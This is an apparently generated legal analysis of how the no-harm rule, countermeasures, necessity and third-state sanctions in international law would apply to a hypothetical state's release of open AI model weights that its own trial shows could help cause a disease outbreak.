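The duty comes from a dispute over a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The tribunal limited the rule to serious cases with "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

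The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 extended the idea beyond pollution. Two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The court said that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights.

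In *Pulp Mills* (Argentina v. Uruguay, 2010), the ICJ described the environmental version of the no-harm rule as a duty to "use all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state that takes reasonable precautions has complied even if harm follows. What counts as reasonable depends on how serious the danger is, what the state knew and what it could do.

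In its climate opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice recorded a disagreement among governments about how far this duty reaches. Most thought it applied to climate change, but others argued that it covers only direct harm from one state to another and that climate change is too cumulative and global. The court sided with the majority. *Climate* (2025), from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), notes that the opinion was unanimous. The court also held that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters, which helps A in variant 3.

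However, the court was asked about the environment and, quoting an earlier International Court of Justice case, said that it "cannot anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down".

The older law helps A argue that the duty extends beyond the environment. *Corfu Channel* did not involve pollution, and the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm, a companion text to the Articles on State Responsibility, define harm to include harm to people and property. The articles also apply to lawful activities, so A need not show that publishing software is forbidden. But they cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". Although a virus that crosses a border is physical, the weights are information, and a group of strangers must decide to commit a crime before the outbreak can happen. This makes it harder to argue that the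 outbreak is a physical consequence of the release.

R would say that this decision breaks the link. A would answer that Albania was responsible for mines that someone else may have laid. The comparison is strongest if the group worked inside R, where R's police could have stopped it. If the group downloaded the model and did everything in A, A's police were better placed to act, and R's territory was only where the file first appeared.

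### Does the duty apply to cyberspace?

Some lawyers argue that states already have a duty to police harmful activity on their networks, but the evidence is divided. In 2015, a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online, but called this a voluntary, non-binding norm. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* treats a similar rule as existing law. *Cyber Due Diligence* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) lists Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as states that have expressed doubts about a binding rule.

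Coco and de Souza Dias think the argument over a special cyber rule is misguided. In their view, general international law applies online unless states agree otherwise, so the *Corfu Channel* principle and the duty to prevent cross-border harm already apply, along with duties under human rights law and the law of armed conflict. Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, reaches a similar conclusion and argues that non-physical harm can count. He also reports that some governments hesitate because they worry they lack the capacity to comply, and others because they fear the rule would encourage too much control of the internet.

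Even if these authors are right, their rule was designed for hacking. It requires a state to act when someone launches a harmful operation from its territory or through its networks. Releasing weights is not such an operation. If a criminal in a third country uses R's model to attack A's hospitals, the attack may never touch a server in R. To cover this, the rule would have to expand from a duty to stop attacks to a duty not to distribute tools. Governments that buy software flaws and keep them secret for their own hackers to use have reasons to resist that.

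*From Compute to Coercion*, a conference paper on AI and covert pressure between states, proposes that governments meet their due-diligence duties, where they have them, by regulating the companies that rent out computing power, which can identify customers, keep records and cut off access. The paper would make the burden depend on how severe and likely the harm is, what the state knows about it and how much control the state has over it. If the duty did apply to R, its position on those criteria would be poor before Day 30, because the possible harm is grave, R's own trial has revealed the danger, and R could simply withhold the weights. Afterwards R controls very little, and a duty of reasonable care could require only steps such as removing the official copy and warning other governments.

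A good lawyer for A would therefore argue that the release itself was the failure of care, most confidently in variants 1 and 2, where R did more than overlook someone else's project. Kreuzer argues that the rule also forbids a state to cause the harm itself. In variant 3, A has to show either that R had the legal power to stop the firm and chose not to use it, or that R should have given itself that power.

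### Day 30 or Day 90?

Even if the duty binds R, A has no wrong to respond to until R breaches it. Under Article 14(3), a state that must prevent an event breaches its obligation "when the event occurs". On this reading, R is in breach on Day 90, when the outbreak begins, and A has no claim during the two months after the release.

The ICJ applied this rule in the Bosnian case. Serbia's duty to act arose as soon as it learned, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. But the court held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. So R could be careless for months before its carelessness becomes a breach.

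Kreuzer disagrees about the duty to prevent harm, arguing that a state can breach it without causing harm. If the law requires reasonable care, a state that takes none has already broken it. A 2015 ICJ judgment about a road that Costa Rica built along its border with Nicaragua gives this view some support. The court found no proof that the road had significantly harmed Nicaragua, but still held that Costa Rica had broken international law by failing to assess the environmental risk before it started building.

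Under the 2015 judgment, if such an assessment confirms a risk of significant cross-border harm, the state must also notify the countries at risk and consult them in good faith, where that is necessary to decide how to reduce the danger. R's own trial serves as its assessment, and the result is clear. If the same steps apply to dangerous software, R must consult A before Day 30, and publicly announcing a fixed date without offering to discuss it would hardly be enough.

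This is probably the earliest breach that A could plausibly allege. It would entitle A to be consulted and to see R's results, but not to veto the release. In *Pulp Mills* the court found that Uruguay had broken its treaty duties to inform and negotiate, but did not order it to dismantle the mill.

R's announcement on Day 0 that it will publish the weights is not itself the breach. In a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the ICJ held in 1997 that Czechoslovakia had acted unlawfully when it diverted the river, not during the year it spent building the works to do so. A state that is preparing a wrongful act can still change its mind.

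After Day 90, A could prove a breach more easily than it could recover damages. Serbia could not escape responsibility by arguing that its efforts would have failed anyway. But the court awarded Bosnia no compensation for the failure to prevent the genocide, because it could not be sufficiently certain that Serbia's intervention would have averted the killing. A would similarly have to show that the group used R's model and could not have caused the outbreak without it. A court might well declare that R broke the law but award A little or nothing for the outbreak.

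### Must states already regulate dangerous AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already obliges every state to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They start from the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the possible damage is serious or irreversible. They regard this as a general principle of international law that has spread from the environment to public health and technology. They then argue that it is part of the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. If both steps hold, a government cannot wait for proof that AI is dangerous before regulating it.

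The first step has weak support. Many environmental treaties include precaution, and in 2011 a chamber of the law of the sea tribunal saw a trend towards making it customary law. But Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that a WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary rule. They also note that the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who favours the principle, confines it to the environment. They concede that the strongest version, which would make developers prove that a product is safe, has too little international support. The ICJ declined to shift the burden of proof in that way in *Pulp Mills*.

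The article addresses a risk whose existence experts dispute, but R has run a trial and knows what its model does. A can therefore drop the precautionary principle and rely on the ordinary standard of the Human Rights Committee, the UN body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The committee expects states to exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and it considers that a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. That would put the breach at Day 30 or earlier, when R published the weights or failed to stop the firm.

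The people at risk include A's population, but human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own territory or jurisdiction. Druzin and colleagues cite the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which said in 2017 that a state can be responsible for serious environmental damage its activities cause to people abroad. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in 2024. It refused to hear a climate case that young people in Portugal had brought against 32 other countries, because the applicants were not within those countries' jurisdiction. The Human Rights Committee is closer to the Inter-American position, but its views do not bind states.

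Decisions about distant threats have also reached cautious results. The article relies on a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the committee considered the dangers of sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. The committee found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to their culture and to private and family life, but it did not find a violation of the right to life.

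Even a court that accepted the whole argument might not condemn a release. States can choose how to protect life, and the article deliberately leaves open what form AI regulation should take. A government could say that it requires safety tests, checks that companies have done them and has decided that openness is worth the remaining risk. That defence would work for most releases, but R would find it much harder to make, given its own test results.

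Precaution is more useful to A as a defence of its own measures. Druzin and colleagues describe a weaker version of the principle, which permits but does not require states to regulate uncertain risks. In a dispute about asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a qualified minority of scientists. So if A bans products built on R's model, it need not wait for scientific consensus to invoke the trade exception for human life and health. This helps justify what A does within its own market, but it does not prove that R did anything wrong.

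### The freedom to publish

R could also argue that human rights law covers the release. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information of all kinds, "regardless of frontiers". It is unsettled whether this includes weights. Nobody reads billions of numbers for their meaning, but researchers study, modify and share weights to build on each other's work, much as they do with computer code.

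The right belongs to people, so R cannot claim it for its own laboratory. In variant 3, the firm's researchers could claim it against R, and users anywhere could argue that they have a right to receive what the firm publishes. The covenant does not bind China or the UAE. China, whose companies publish many of the leading open models, has signed it but not ratified it, and the UAE has not joined.

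Article 19 also allows restrictions that are clearly set out in law and necessary to protect national security, public health or the rights of others. A rule blocking one model because a trial showed that it helps novices make a pathogen would probably meet that test. A ban on all open models above a certain size would be harder to defend, because it would cover many models that nobody has shown to be dangerous.

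Governments have restricted publication on this ground before. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he could publish work on making H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. He obtained it, and the paper appeared. A Dutch court agreed in 2013 that he had needed the licence, but an appeal court later set that ruling aside without settling the question. A government committed to free science can therefore still claim the power to review a dangerous publication before it appears, and R could have done so.

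## Could an injured state take countermeasures or plead necessity?

State A may want to go beyond retorsion and the trade exceptions, for example by freezing R's central bank reserves, suspending an aviation agreement or breaking into R's computers. Each of these steps may breach a duty that A owes R. The Articles on State Responsibility offer two possible excuses. A countermeasure, under Articles 22 and 49 to 53, responds to a wrong that R has already committed. Necessity, under Article 25, does not require a wrong by R, but A has to show that breaking the rule was its only way to escape a grave and imminent danger.

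### How a lawful countermeasure works

The textbook example of a countermeasure comes from a 1978 dispute between France and the United States over air services. Under a 1946 agreement and a later exchange of notes, American airlines could fly from the west coast to Paris via London. According to IILJ's *Air Services Agreement Case* (2016), Pan American announced that passengers on this route would change to a smaller plane in London, and France objected that the agreement did not allow it. French police refused to let passengers off a Pan Am flight in Paris, and the United States responded by ordering Air France to stop flying to Los Angeles.

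The governments took the dispute to three arbitrators, whose award the United Nations published as *Case concerning the Air Services Agreement of 27 March 1946*. They held that the agreement allowed the change of plane and that the American response was lawful. Grounding Air France would normally have broken the agreement, but France had broken it first, was still breaking it, and could end the dispute by letting Pan Am's passengers off the plane.

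A is in a much weaker position because R may not have breached any obligation and, after Day 30, could not undo the release.

### Is there a breach to respond to?

A countermeasure requires a breach that has already happened. The International Law Commission calls this "a fundamental prerequisite" in its commentary, which ILSA's *Countermeasures* reprints.

Between Day 0 and Day 30, A's best claim is that R has refused to consult. Suppose A asks on Day 5 for talks and for the test results, and R refuses both. If the duty to consult applies to software, R is then arguably in breach, and A may take countermeasures to obtain the talks and the results. A could also press for a short postponement, arguing that R must wait until the talks are over. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ held that Uruguay should not have authorised the mills while the consultation procedure was still running, but that ruling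 rested on a river treaty with its own timetable.

If A goes further and tries to prevent the release, it is responding to a breach that it only expects. Lawyers call this an anticipatory countermeasure, and there is little support for it. Austria's 2024 statement, collected in CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*, rejects hacking another state before that state has committed a wrong. Its example is planting "logic bombs", hidden code that does damage when triggered later. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* also rejects anticipatory countermeasures.

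Denmark is more flexible, saying that a state need not have suffered actual harm before it responds. It gives the example of a hacking operation that the target's defences stopped. This view helps A between Day 30 and Day 90, when the weights are public but nobody is ill. It helps much less before Day 30, when R has only announced a plan, because the attacker in Denmark's example had at least launched an operation.

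A can argue for an exception because a release is irreversible, so an excuse available only afterwards comes too late. This is a serious argument, but it is about what the law should be. If states accepted it, A could respond to a breach that R might never commit by actually committing one itself.

### What A can still demand after the release

Article 49 allows A to take countermeasures only to make R stop its breach and make reparation, not to punish it. A does not lose the right to take countermeasures as soon as the wrongful act ends. The Commission explains that otherwise a state could do serious damage, stop, and then refuse to make reparation without facing countermeasures.

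R could argue that publishing took only moments, so there is nothing left to stop. A has a stronger argument if it describes the breach as a continuing failure to take reasonable care. On that view, R is still in breach as long as it hosts the files, releases improved versions or helps users run them, and A can demand that it stop.

A's most useful lawful demand is probably for help in limiting the harm. R may have records of who downloaded the weights from the official page, and the trial data will show which laboratory steps the model makes easier. After the outbreak, that information could help A's investigators find the group and help A's health authorities prepare for a second attack. A can argue that R's duty to prevent harm lasts as long as the danger does and includes warning those at risk, as in *Corfu Channel*.

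Compensation is a lawful aim too, but A may struggle to prove that the release caused the outbreak. If R owes little or nothing, a heavy countermeasure to make it pay is hard to defend.

A probably most wants a promise that R will not publish its next model, which may be more dangerous. Article 30 of the Articles requires a state in breach to give assurances against repetition "if circumstances so require". But the Commission doubts that a state that has stopped its breach and paid compensation could properly face countermeasures just for refusing a symbolic remedy such as an apology, and says similar considerations apply to assurances. So A has the least legal leverage over the next release. A's case is stronger if R has already announced a successor, because a promise is then more than a formality.

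Tribunals also look at a state's actual reasons for acting. In the early 2000s, during a dispute with the United States over sugar, Mexico taxed soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar. The American companies Archer Daniels Midland and Tate & Lyle sued, and Mexico called the tax a countermeasure. In 2007 the tribunal found that Mexico had not enacted it to make the United States comply with the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). If A's ministers promise voters that their measures will punish R, R's lawyers will cite those statements as evidence that A was not trying to make R comply with its obligations.

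### Which duties A may suspend

A countermeasure excuses A only for breaching duties it owes to R. A can suspend an aviation agreement with R even if this harms airlines and passengers in other countries, because the Commission accepts that such side effects are unavoidable. But R's wrongdoing does not excuse A for breaching a duty to C, where a company hosts a copy of the weights.

In variant 3, A might want to seize the assets of the firm that published the weights. If an investment treaty protects the firm, a tribunal may decide that the protection belongs to the firm itself and not just to its government. Another corn syrup company won on that argument against Mexico in *Corn Products International* (2008), where the tribunal held that a countermeasure against the United States could not take away the company's own rights.

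Trade restrictions raise a different problem because WTO members have agreed to settle trade disputes through the organisation. A panel said in 2000 that retaliation can take place only within that system. R's breach would not be a breach of trade law, so A could argue that this limit does not apply. The European Communities, a third party in a WTO case about the Mexican tax, called it a "difficult question" whether countermeasures can excuse breaches of WTO duties. A would usually be safer relying on the security exception in Article XXI.

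Under Article 50, A's countermeasures may not involve force, violate fundamental human rights or break peremptory norms, which are the few rules, such as the ban on genocide, that states cannot set aside even by agreement. A must also respect R's embassies and follow any dispute settlement procedure the two states have agreed on.

The ban on force extends to threats. In 2000 Surinamese patrol boats ordered an oil rig working for Guyana's licensee out of disputed waters. An arbitral tribunal held in 2007 that this was a threat of force, which Suriname could not justify as a countermeasure. If A's hackers burned out the processors in R's datacentre, A would face the same objection.

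Hacking that does not amount to a use of force may be lawful, however. Dias discusses the 2022 ransomware attack in which criminals crippled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems. In her view, if another state had been responsible for the attack or for failing to stop it, Costa Rica could have tried to disable the servers that launched it. By analogy, A might temporarily take R's official download page offline after Day 30. This would do little about copies elsewhere, but it would directly interrupt the conduct that A says is unlawful.

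Article 49 also requires A to choose, as far as possible, measures that allow it to resume its obligations later. Taking the page offline fits this rule better than wiping the laboratory's disks. Similarly, A can unfreeze reserves, but it cannot easily return them once it has spent them on outbreak victims.

### How severe the response may be

Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake. The harm on each side need not be equal. In the *Air Services* case, the American order harmed the French airline rather more than the original ban had harmed Pan Am. The tribunal still accepted it, because the United States had signed many similar agreements with other countries and had a principle to defend as well as one airline's revenue. The arbitrators admitted that they could judge proportionality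 only very roughly, and one of them, Paul Reuter, had serious doubts about the result.

A can use this reasoning. R's release matters to A partly because of what other governments may publish if R faces no consequences.

The Danube case shows that a state can fail the same test even when it has been wronged. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams, and Hungary unlawfully abandoned its part. Czechoslovakia then built a diversion on its own territory and took between 80 and 90 per cent of the water on the stretch they shared. The court rejected Czechoslovakia's defence of countermeasures because the diversion had deprived Hungary of a fair share of the river, with continuing effects on the surrounding land. R's people likewise have interests that A must weigh, including access to imported food and medicine.

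The Commission also notes that a response in the same field as the breach is more likely to be proportionate, so A should first consider responses under agreements on research and technology. The table applies these rules to A's best case at each stage, on the assumption that the duties of care and consultation cover software.

| Period | R's alleged breach | What A can demand | Measure A might defend |
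|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 to 30 | Refusing to consult | Talks, test results, a pause during talks | Suspending a research agreement |
| Day 30 to 90 | Publishing without reasonable care | Removal of the official copy, download records, test results | Suspending an aviation agreement; taking the download page offline |
| After Day 90 | Failing to prevent the outbreak | The same, plus compensation | Freezing part of R's reserves, with exceptions for food and medicine |

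Even the last row depends on evidence that the group used R's model. Without that evidence, A can weigh its freeze only against the injury of living with a new risk, which is real but much smaller than the injury from an outbreak.

### Notice, talks and courts

Before acting, A must call on R to stop and make reparation, tell R that it has decided on countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. It can take all these steps on the same day. The tribunal in the *Air Services* case refused to forbid countermeasures during negotiations, though it urged states to use them with moderation.

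Article 52 lets A skip the notice of countermeasures when it must act urgently to preserve its rights. The Commission had asset freezes in mind, because a warned state can move its money within hours. Costa Rica would go further and waive every procedural step that would defeat the purpose of the countermeasure. Denmark accepts that notice may not always be feasible in cyberspace. Dias thinks the existing rules are already flexible enough for fast and covert operations. But urgency excuses only the missing notice, so it doesn't solve A's problem before Day 30.

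A must suspend its countermeasures once the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both states. R can bring this about easily. After the weights have spread, it loses little by taking down its own copy, and if it then agrees to go to the ICJ, A has to stop and ask the judges for an interim order instead. A promise to arbitrate is not enough, because a dispute is not before a tribunal until the tribunal exists, and a Security Council debate doesn't count. If R then ignores the court, A may resume its countermeasures. Under Article 53, A must end them permanently once R has ended the breach and made reparation.

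### The price of a mistake

A state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril", according to the Commission. If R never broke a rule, R becomes the injured state and may take countermeasures of its own. In the Commission's view, an honest belief that R broke a rule is not enough. The *Air Services* tribunal's remark that each state establishes its own legal situation towards others might suggest otherwise, but the Commission rejects that reading because the tribunal went on to find that France had broken the agreement.

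A has to prove its case if the dispute reaches a court. According to CCDCOE, international courts and tribunals tend to ask for "clear and convincing evidence". Governments require less evidence when a state acts. Canada asks for reasonable grounds to believe that the accused state was responsible, and neither Canada nor the Czech Republic thinks that the injured state must publish its evidence in full. That would spare A from revealing its intelligence sources, but it doesn't protect A if its conclusion is wrong.

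In R's case, the law is harder to get right than the facts. R has announced the release and run the trial itself, so A may have excellent evidence of what happened. But no court has held that the duty to prevent harm covers publishing software, so A could be right about every fact and still lose because the judges find no such duty.

In 2021 Brazil said that governments disagree about whether there is enough practice to make countermeasures part of customary law, and that the Commission's rules on them went beyond writing down existing custom. It also repeated the concern that countermeasures are open to abuse because some states are much stronger than others. Most authorities nevertheless accept the basic right. Dias finds little debate that an injured state may take countermeasures, the ICJ has treated them as available, and the WTO's Appellate Body has described the proportionality rule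 as recognised custom. Brazil's doubts about the details are better founded, since governments still disagree about notice, for example.

Brazil's doubts would also matter politically, because A would need other governments to believe its freeze was lawful, and few states have openly relied on this branch of the law. According to Dias, a rare explicit example is the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that lets the EU respond to economic pressure from other countries.

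### Necessity and the Danube dams

Necessity does not require a breach by the other state, so A could plead it on Day 10. The International Court of Justice accepted in 1997 that the plea is part of customary law, but only for exceptional cases, and held that the pleading state is not the sole judge of whether it applies. The pleading state's act must have been the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act must not have seriously harmed an essential interest of the other state, and the pleading state must not have contributed to the emergency.

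In 1989 Hungary tried to excuse its withdrawal from the Danube project by pleading necessity. The power plant at Gabčíkovo was to release water twice a day, when demand for electricity was highest, which required a huge reservoir upstream and a second dam at Nagymaros to even out the flow. Hungary predicted that groundwater would fall and plants and animals would die out. It also feared that erosion below Nagymaros would damage the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. Slovakia, which had inherited the dispute from Czechoslovakia, answered with its own scientific studies. It called Hungary's account too pessimistic and said that engineers could fix most of the problems.

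The court agreed that Hungary's environment was an essential interest but ruled against Hungary on almost every other point. The judges found the dangers at Nagymaros mostly long-term and, above all, uncertain. Hungary also had other ways to respond, such as treating Budapest's water or adding gravel to the eroding riverbed. And it had helped bring about the situation, having signed a protocol to speed up the work only months before stopping it.

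### The tanker and the bombers

In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker carrying about 120,000 tonnes of crude oil, ran aground off Cornwall, outside what were then British waters. Salvage failed and the ship broke up. Britain bombed the wreck for several days to burn the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification, but stressed the extreme danger and said it had tried everything else first. No government protested, and the Commission treats the episode as an example of necessity. Two years later states agreed on a convention that allows coastal states to intervene in such accidents.

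This is the best precedent for A, because Britain acted before most of the damage had happened. But oil was already leaking from a ship that nobody could save, and Britain bombed a wreck at sea. R's laboratory, by contrast, is on R's territory, and R's government wants to keep it.

Belgium pleaded necessity for the use of force in 1999, when Yugoslavia sued it and nine other NATO members over their bombing campaign during the Kosovo conflict. Belgium argued that the campaign was a lawful humanitarian intervention and, if it was not, that necessity excused it because NATO was preventing a humanitarian catastrophe. The ICJ refused in June 1999 to order a halt to the bombing. It never ruled on the necessity argument because it held in 2004 that it had no jurisdiction.

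That silence does little to help A. Under Article 26, no excuse in the Articles covers the breach of a peremptory norm, and most lawyers place at least the ban on aggression in that category. The Commission also thought that the lawfulness of force must be decided under the rules on force. Necessity might excuse hacking into R's laboratory, but it would be a very weak defence for bombing it.

### Would A's plea succeed?

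Protecting a population from a pathogen is clearly an essential interest. A could also fairly argue that R has less at stake. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, describes the plea as breaking a duty owed to a "less imperilled" state, and R is in no danger if it cannot publish a model on schedule. Deleting the weights would lose R money and research, whereas a freeze on all its reserves could leave it unable to pay for imports. Article 25 also protects the essential interests of the international community as a whole, so R could point to researchers abroad who rely on open models, though it is hard to call their access to this particular model essential.

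The "only way" requirement is much harder to meet. The Commission says the plea fails if a lawful alternative exists, even a more expensive or less convenient one. R would list talks, the Security Council, vaccine stockpiles and tighter checks on laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. A could reply that these reduce the damage but don't prevent the release. A's own measure would then have to prevent the release, and deleting the weights would not do that if R has a backup.

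A's plea of necessity could also fail if A had contributed substantially to the danger. R would argue this if A had sold it the chips knowing what they were for, or if A's own laboratories had published similar models. Tribunals have found such contributions hard to judge. When foreign investors sued Argentina over its emergency measures after its financial collapse in 2001, some tribunals rejected its plea of necessity, partly because its own policies had contributed to the crisis, while another accepted the plea for roughly the worst 17 months.

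### Can a disputed scientific risk be an imminent peril?

The ICJ's judgment in the Danube case gives A some support. The court said that a distant peril can still be imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but it also held that merely fearing a possible peril is not enough. The Commission was slightly more generous in its later commentary. It recognised that experts will often disagree about future dangers, and accepted some uncertainty as long as the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

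So a scientific dispute alone does not defeat the plea. If A had only benchmark scores and a few alarming chat transcripts, it would be in much the same position as Hungary. R's own trial gives A far better evidence of what the model can do, but A still has to show that somebody will use it to cause an outbreak.

One reply is that, with enough users and enough time, somebody will carry out a successful attack. If the chance of one were, for illustration, 10% a year, the probability of at least one success would pass 50% by the end of the seventh year and reach about 88% after 20 years. A could call that close to inevitable.

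But the calculation assumes that stopping R would stop the danger. If another developer would publish an equally capable model six months later, A's sabotage prevents only the attacks that would have happened in those six months. At the same 10% a year, the chance of a deadly epidemic in that time is about 5%, which is a very good reason to negotiate hard and prepare hospitals but is far from certain and inevitable. A's plea is stronger if R's model is far ahead of every other open model, or if other governments have agreed to hold theirs back.

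A could also appeal to the precautionary principle. Nagy (2022), in *Buds to Blossom Later*, asks why the ICJ failed to apply it in the Danube case, where it might have helped Hungary. But even if the court would apply it today, A would be using precaution to excuse hacking someone else's laboratory, and R could reply that the damage from a hacking operation is also uncertain.

A's plea of necessity has its best chance with small defensive measures after Day 90, because the danger is then present and nobody has to predict it. A might suspend flights from the affected region in breach of an aviation agreement, or require a cloud company from C to block the files inside A despite a trade commitment to C. Unlike a countermeasure, necessity can excuse a breach against C, which has done nothing wrong. It would still not excuse breaking into C's servers to delete copies, because A could ask C to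 remove them.

A can rely on the plea only while the emergency lasts, and may have to pay for the losses it causes. Hungary accepted before the court that necessity would not release it from compensating its partner.

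## Could uninjured states take countermeasures too?

If R keeps most of its foreign reserves in State B, a freeze by A alone would hardly hurt R, so A would want B to freeze the reserves it holds. B needs no excuse for retorsion, but freezing R's reserves may breach a duty that B owes R, and A's excuse does not automatically cover B. If only injured states may take countermeasures, A's allies can lawfully do little beyond retorsion and the trade exceptions, however many of them join.

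### What the Articles leave open

Article 48 of the International Law Commission's Articles lets an uninjured state, B, hold R responsible if R owed the duty to a group of states that includes B, to protect an interest the group shares. B can also do so if R owed the duty to the international community as a whole (an obligation *erga omnes*). B can then demand that R stop, promise not to repeat the breach and compensate A, but it cannot claim compensation for itself. It can also sue if a court has jurisdiction. In 2022 the ICJ allowed The Gambia to bring a genocide case against Myanmar, although The Gambia had suffered no special harm.

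The Articles do not settle whether B may back such a demand with countermeasures. Article 49 gives the right to take countermeasures to "an injured State". Article 54 in the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) says only that the rules on countermeasures do not affect the right of states covered by Article 48 to take "lawful measures".

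An earlier draft would have allowed uninjured states to take countermeasures. Of the 35 governments that commented on the idea, six supported it, thirteen opposed it and ten urged caution, according to Jackson and Paddeu's *The Countermeasures of Others*. The Commission then chose the neutral wording and explained that it saw "no clearly recognized entitlement" at the time. Supporters of the right can argue that the Articles left room for it to develop, while opponents can argue that "lawful measures" means only retorsion.

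The *Nicaragua* judgment supports the view that uninjured states may not take countermeasures. The United States accused Nicaragua of arming rebels in El Salvador and attacking Honduras and Costa Rica. The ICJ held that such acts, even if proven, could have justified proportionate countermeasures only by those three countries, not by the United States. However, the court was mainly concerned with the American use of force, and did not consider what uninjured states may do when a country breaks a duty it owes to everyone. It has not ruled on that question since.

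### Does R owe its duty to everyone?

The accepted list of obligations owed to all is short. According to Jackson and Paddeu, its core consists of the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination, and the right of peoples to self-determination.

In its 2025 climate opinion, the ICJ said that the duties to protect the climate, including the customary duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, are owed to all states. It reasoned that all states share an interest in global commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. It confirmed that uninjured states may demand an end to a breach and reparation for its victims, but did not say that they may take countermeasures.

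B could argue that R broke the same duty to prevent harm, and that a contagious pathogen, like a greenhouse gas, can reach every country. R would answer that the court relied on the shared atmosphere, not just on the scale of the danger, and that ordinary cross-border harm concerns only the source state and the victim state. In the Trail smelter dispute, only the United States had a claim. B therefore has to persuade others that the duty covers publishing AI weights and that R owes it to all states. No court has held either. The second would probably be the easier of the two to accept if the model could help cause a pandemic.

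B might itself be an injured state under the Biological Weapons Convention, in which case it would not need Article 54. The convention's parties undertook to rule out biological weapons "for the sake of all mankind". The Commission gives disarmament treaties as an example of agreements in which one party's breach can injure every other party, because each gives up its weapons on the understanding that the others will too. But the breach would have to radically change the position of all the parties, and R has probably not broken the convention.

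Between Day 30 and Day 90, A may also be an uninjured state. If R owes the duty of care separately to each country it endangers, A can claim an injury of its own. But if R owes it only to states collectively, A is no more affected than any other state until the outbreak, and its suspension of an aviation agreement during those two months would depend on the same disputed right as B's freeze.

### What coalitions have done

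Groups of states have imposed sanctions over serious violations in countries including Zimbabwe, Belarus, Libya, Syria, Venezuela and Myanmar. Several scholars, including Martin Dawidowicz, conclude that customary international law already allows uninjured states to take countermeasures when a state breaks an obligation owed to all.

Jackson and Paddeu are less sure. They argue that many of these sanctions may have broken no rule, in which case they are not evidence of a right to take countermeasures, and that most came from Western governments. Governments also seldom say that they are taking countermeasures, although a practice becomes customary law only if states believe that the law allows it. Dawidowicz infers this belief from the practice itself, since he thinks that only a right to take countermeasures can explain why the sanctions were lawful. Jackson and Paddeu reply that a government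 may have thought its sanctions lawful for another reason, or accepted the risk that they were not. They conclude that the law remains uncertain, and their objection about belief is hard to answer while the governments that use sanctions most avoid taking a legal position.

### Russia's frozen reserves

The largest example began in February 2022, when Western governments blocked transactions with Russia's central bank days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Soha's *Uỷ ban châu Âu tiết lộ số tiền thu về* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, says the EU and the G7 countries froze about €300 billion in Russian assets. Most of these are at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. Russia still owns the assets but cannot sell or move them.

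Governments and lawyers have defended the freeze in three ways:

1. It breaks no rule, provided state immunity does not cover a freeze by government order. Jackson and Paddeu add that a freeze is far milder than the trade embargo that the ICJ did not treat as an unlawful intervention in *Nicaragua*.
2. It is a countermeasure in the general interest. Russia's invasion violated the ban on aggression, which it owes to every state, and a freeze puts pressure on Russia to stop and pay reparations. Governments can also lift it.
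3. The allies are injured states themselves. In late 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Washington counted countries that had "bankrolled" Ukraine among those Russia had specially affected.

The argument about injured allies would avoid the dispute over Article 54, but it is too broad, because a state could make itself injured just by choosing to help the victim. For example, B could send A vaccines after the outbreak and then claim a right to take countermeasures against R. B would have a better claim if the epidemic forced it to close its own schools or treat its own patients.

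Giving the money to Ukraine is harder to justify than freezing it, because it is much harder to reverse. Supporters say that Russia owes Ukraine far more than the frozen sum, so Ukraine could deduct the payment from that debt. But the debt does not by itself give Belgium a right to pay Ukraine out of Russia's reserves. Jackson and Paddeu note that the governments considering confiscation accepted that they would have to justify it as a countermeasure.

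So far the EU has taken only the income from Russian assets. Euroclear reinvests the cash that builds up when Russian-owned securities mature, and since 2024 most of the profit has gone to support Ukraine. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026) puts the total at €8 billion, including €1.4 billion in August 2026. The European Commission argues that this income does not belong to Russia, because Euroclear owes its clients no interest on such balances. If that is right, the EU does not need to justify taking it as a countermeasure. Soha reports that a Belgian legal source disagreed, telling the Russian state agency TASS that this is like saying a depositor does not own the interest on a bank account.

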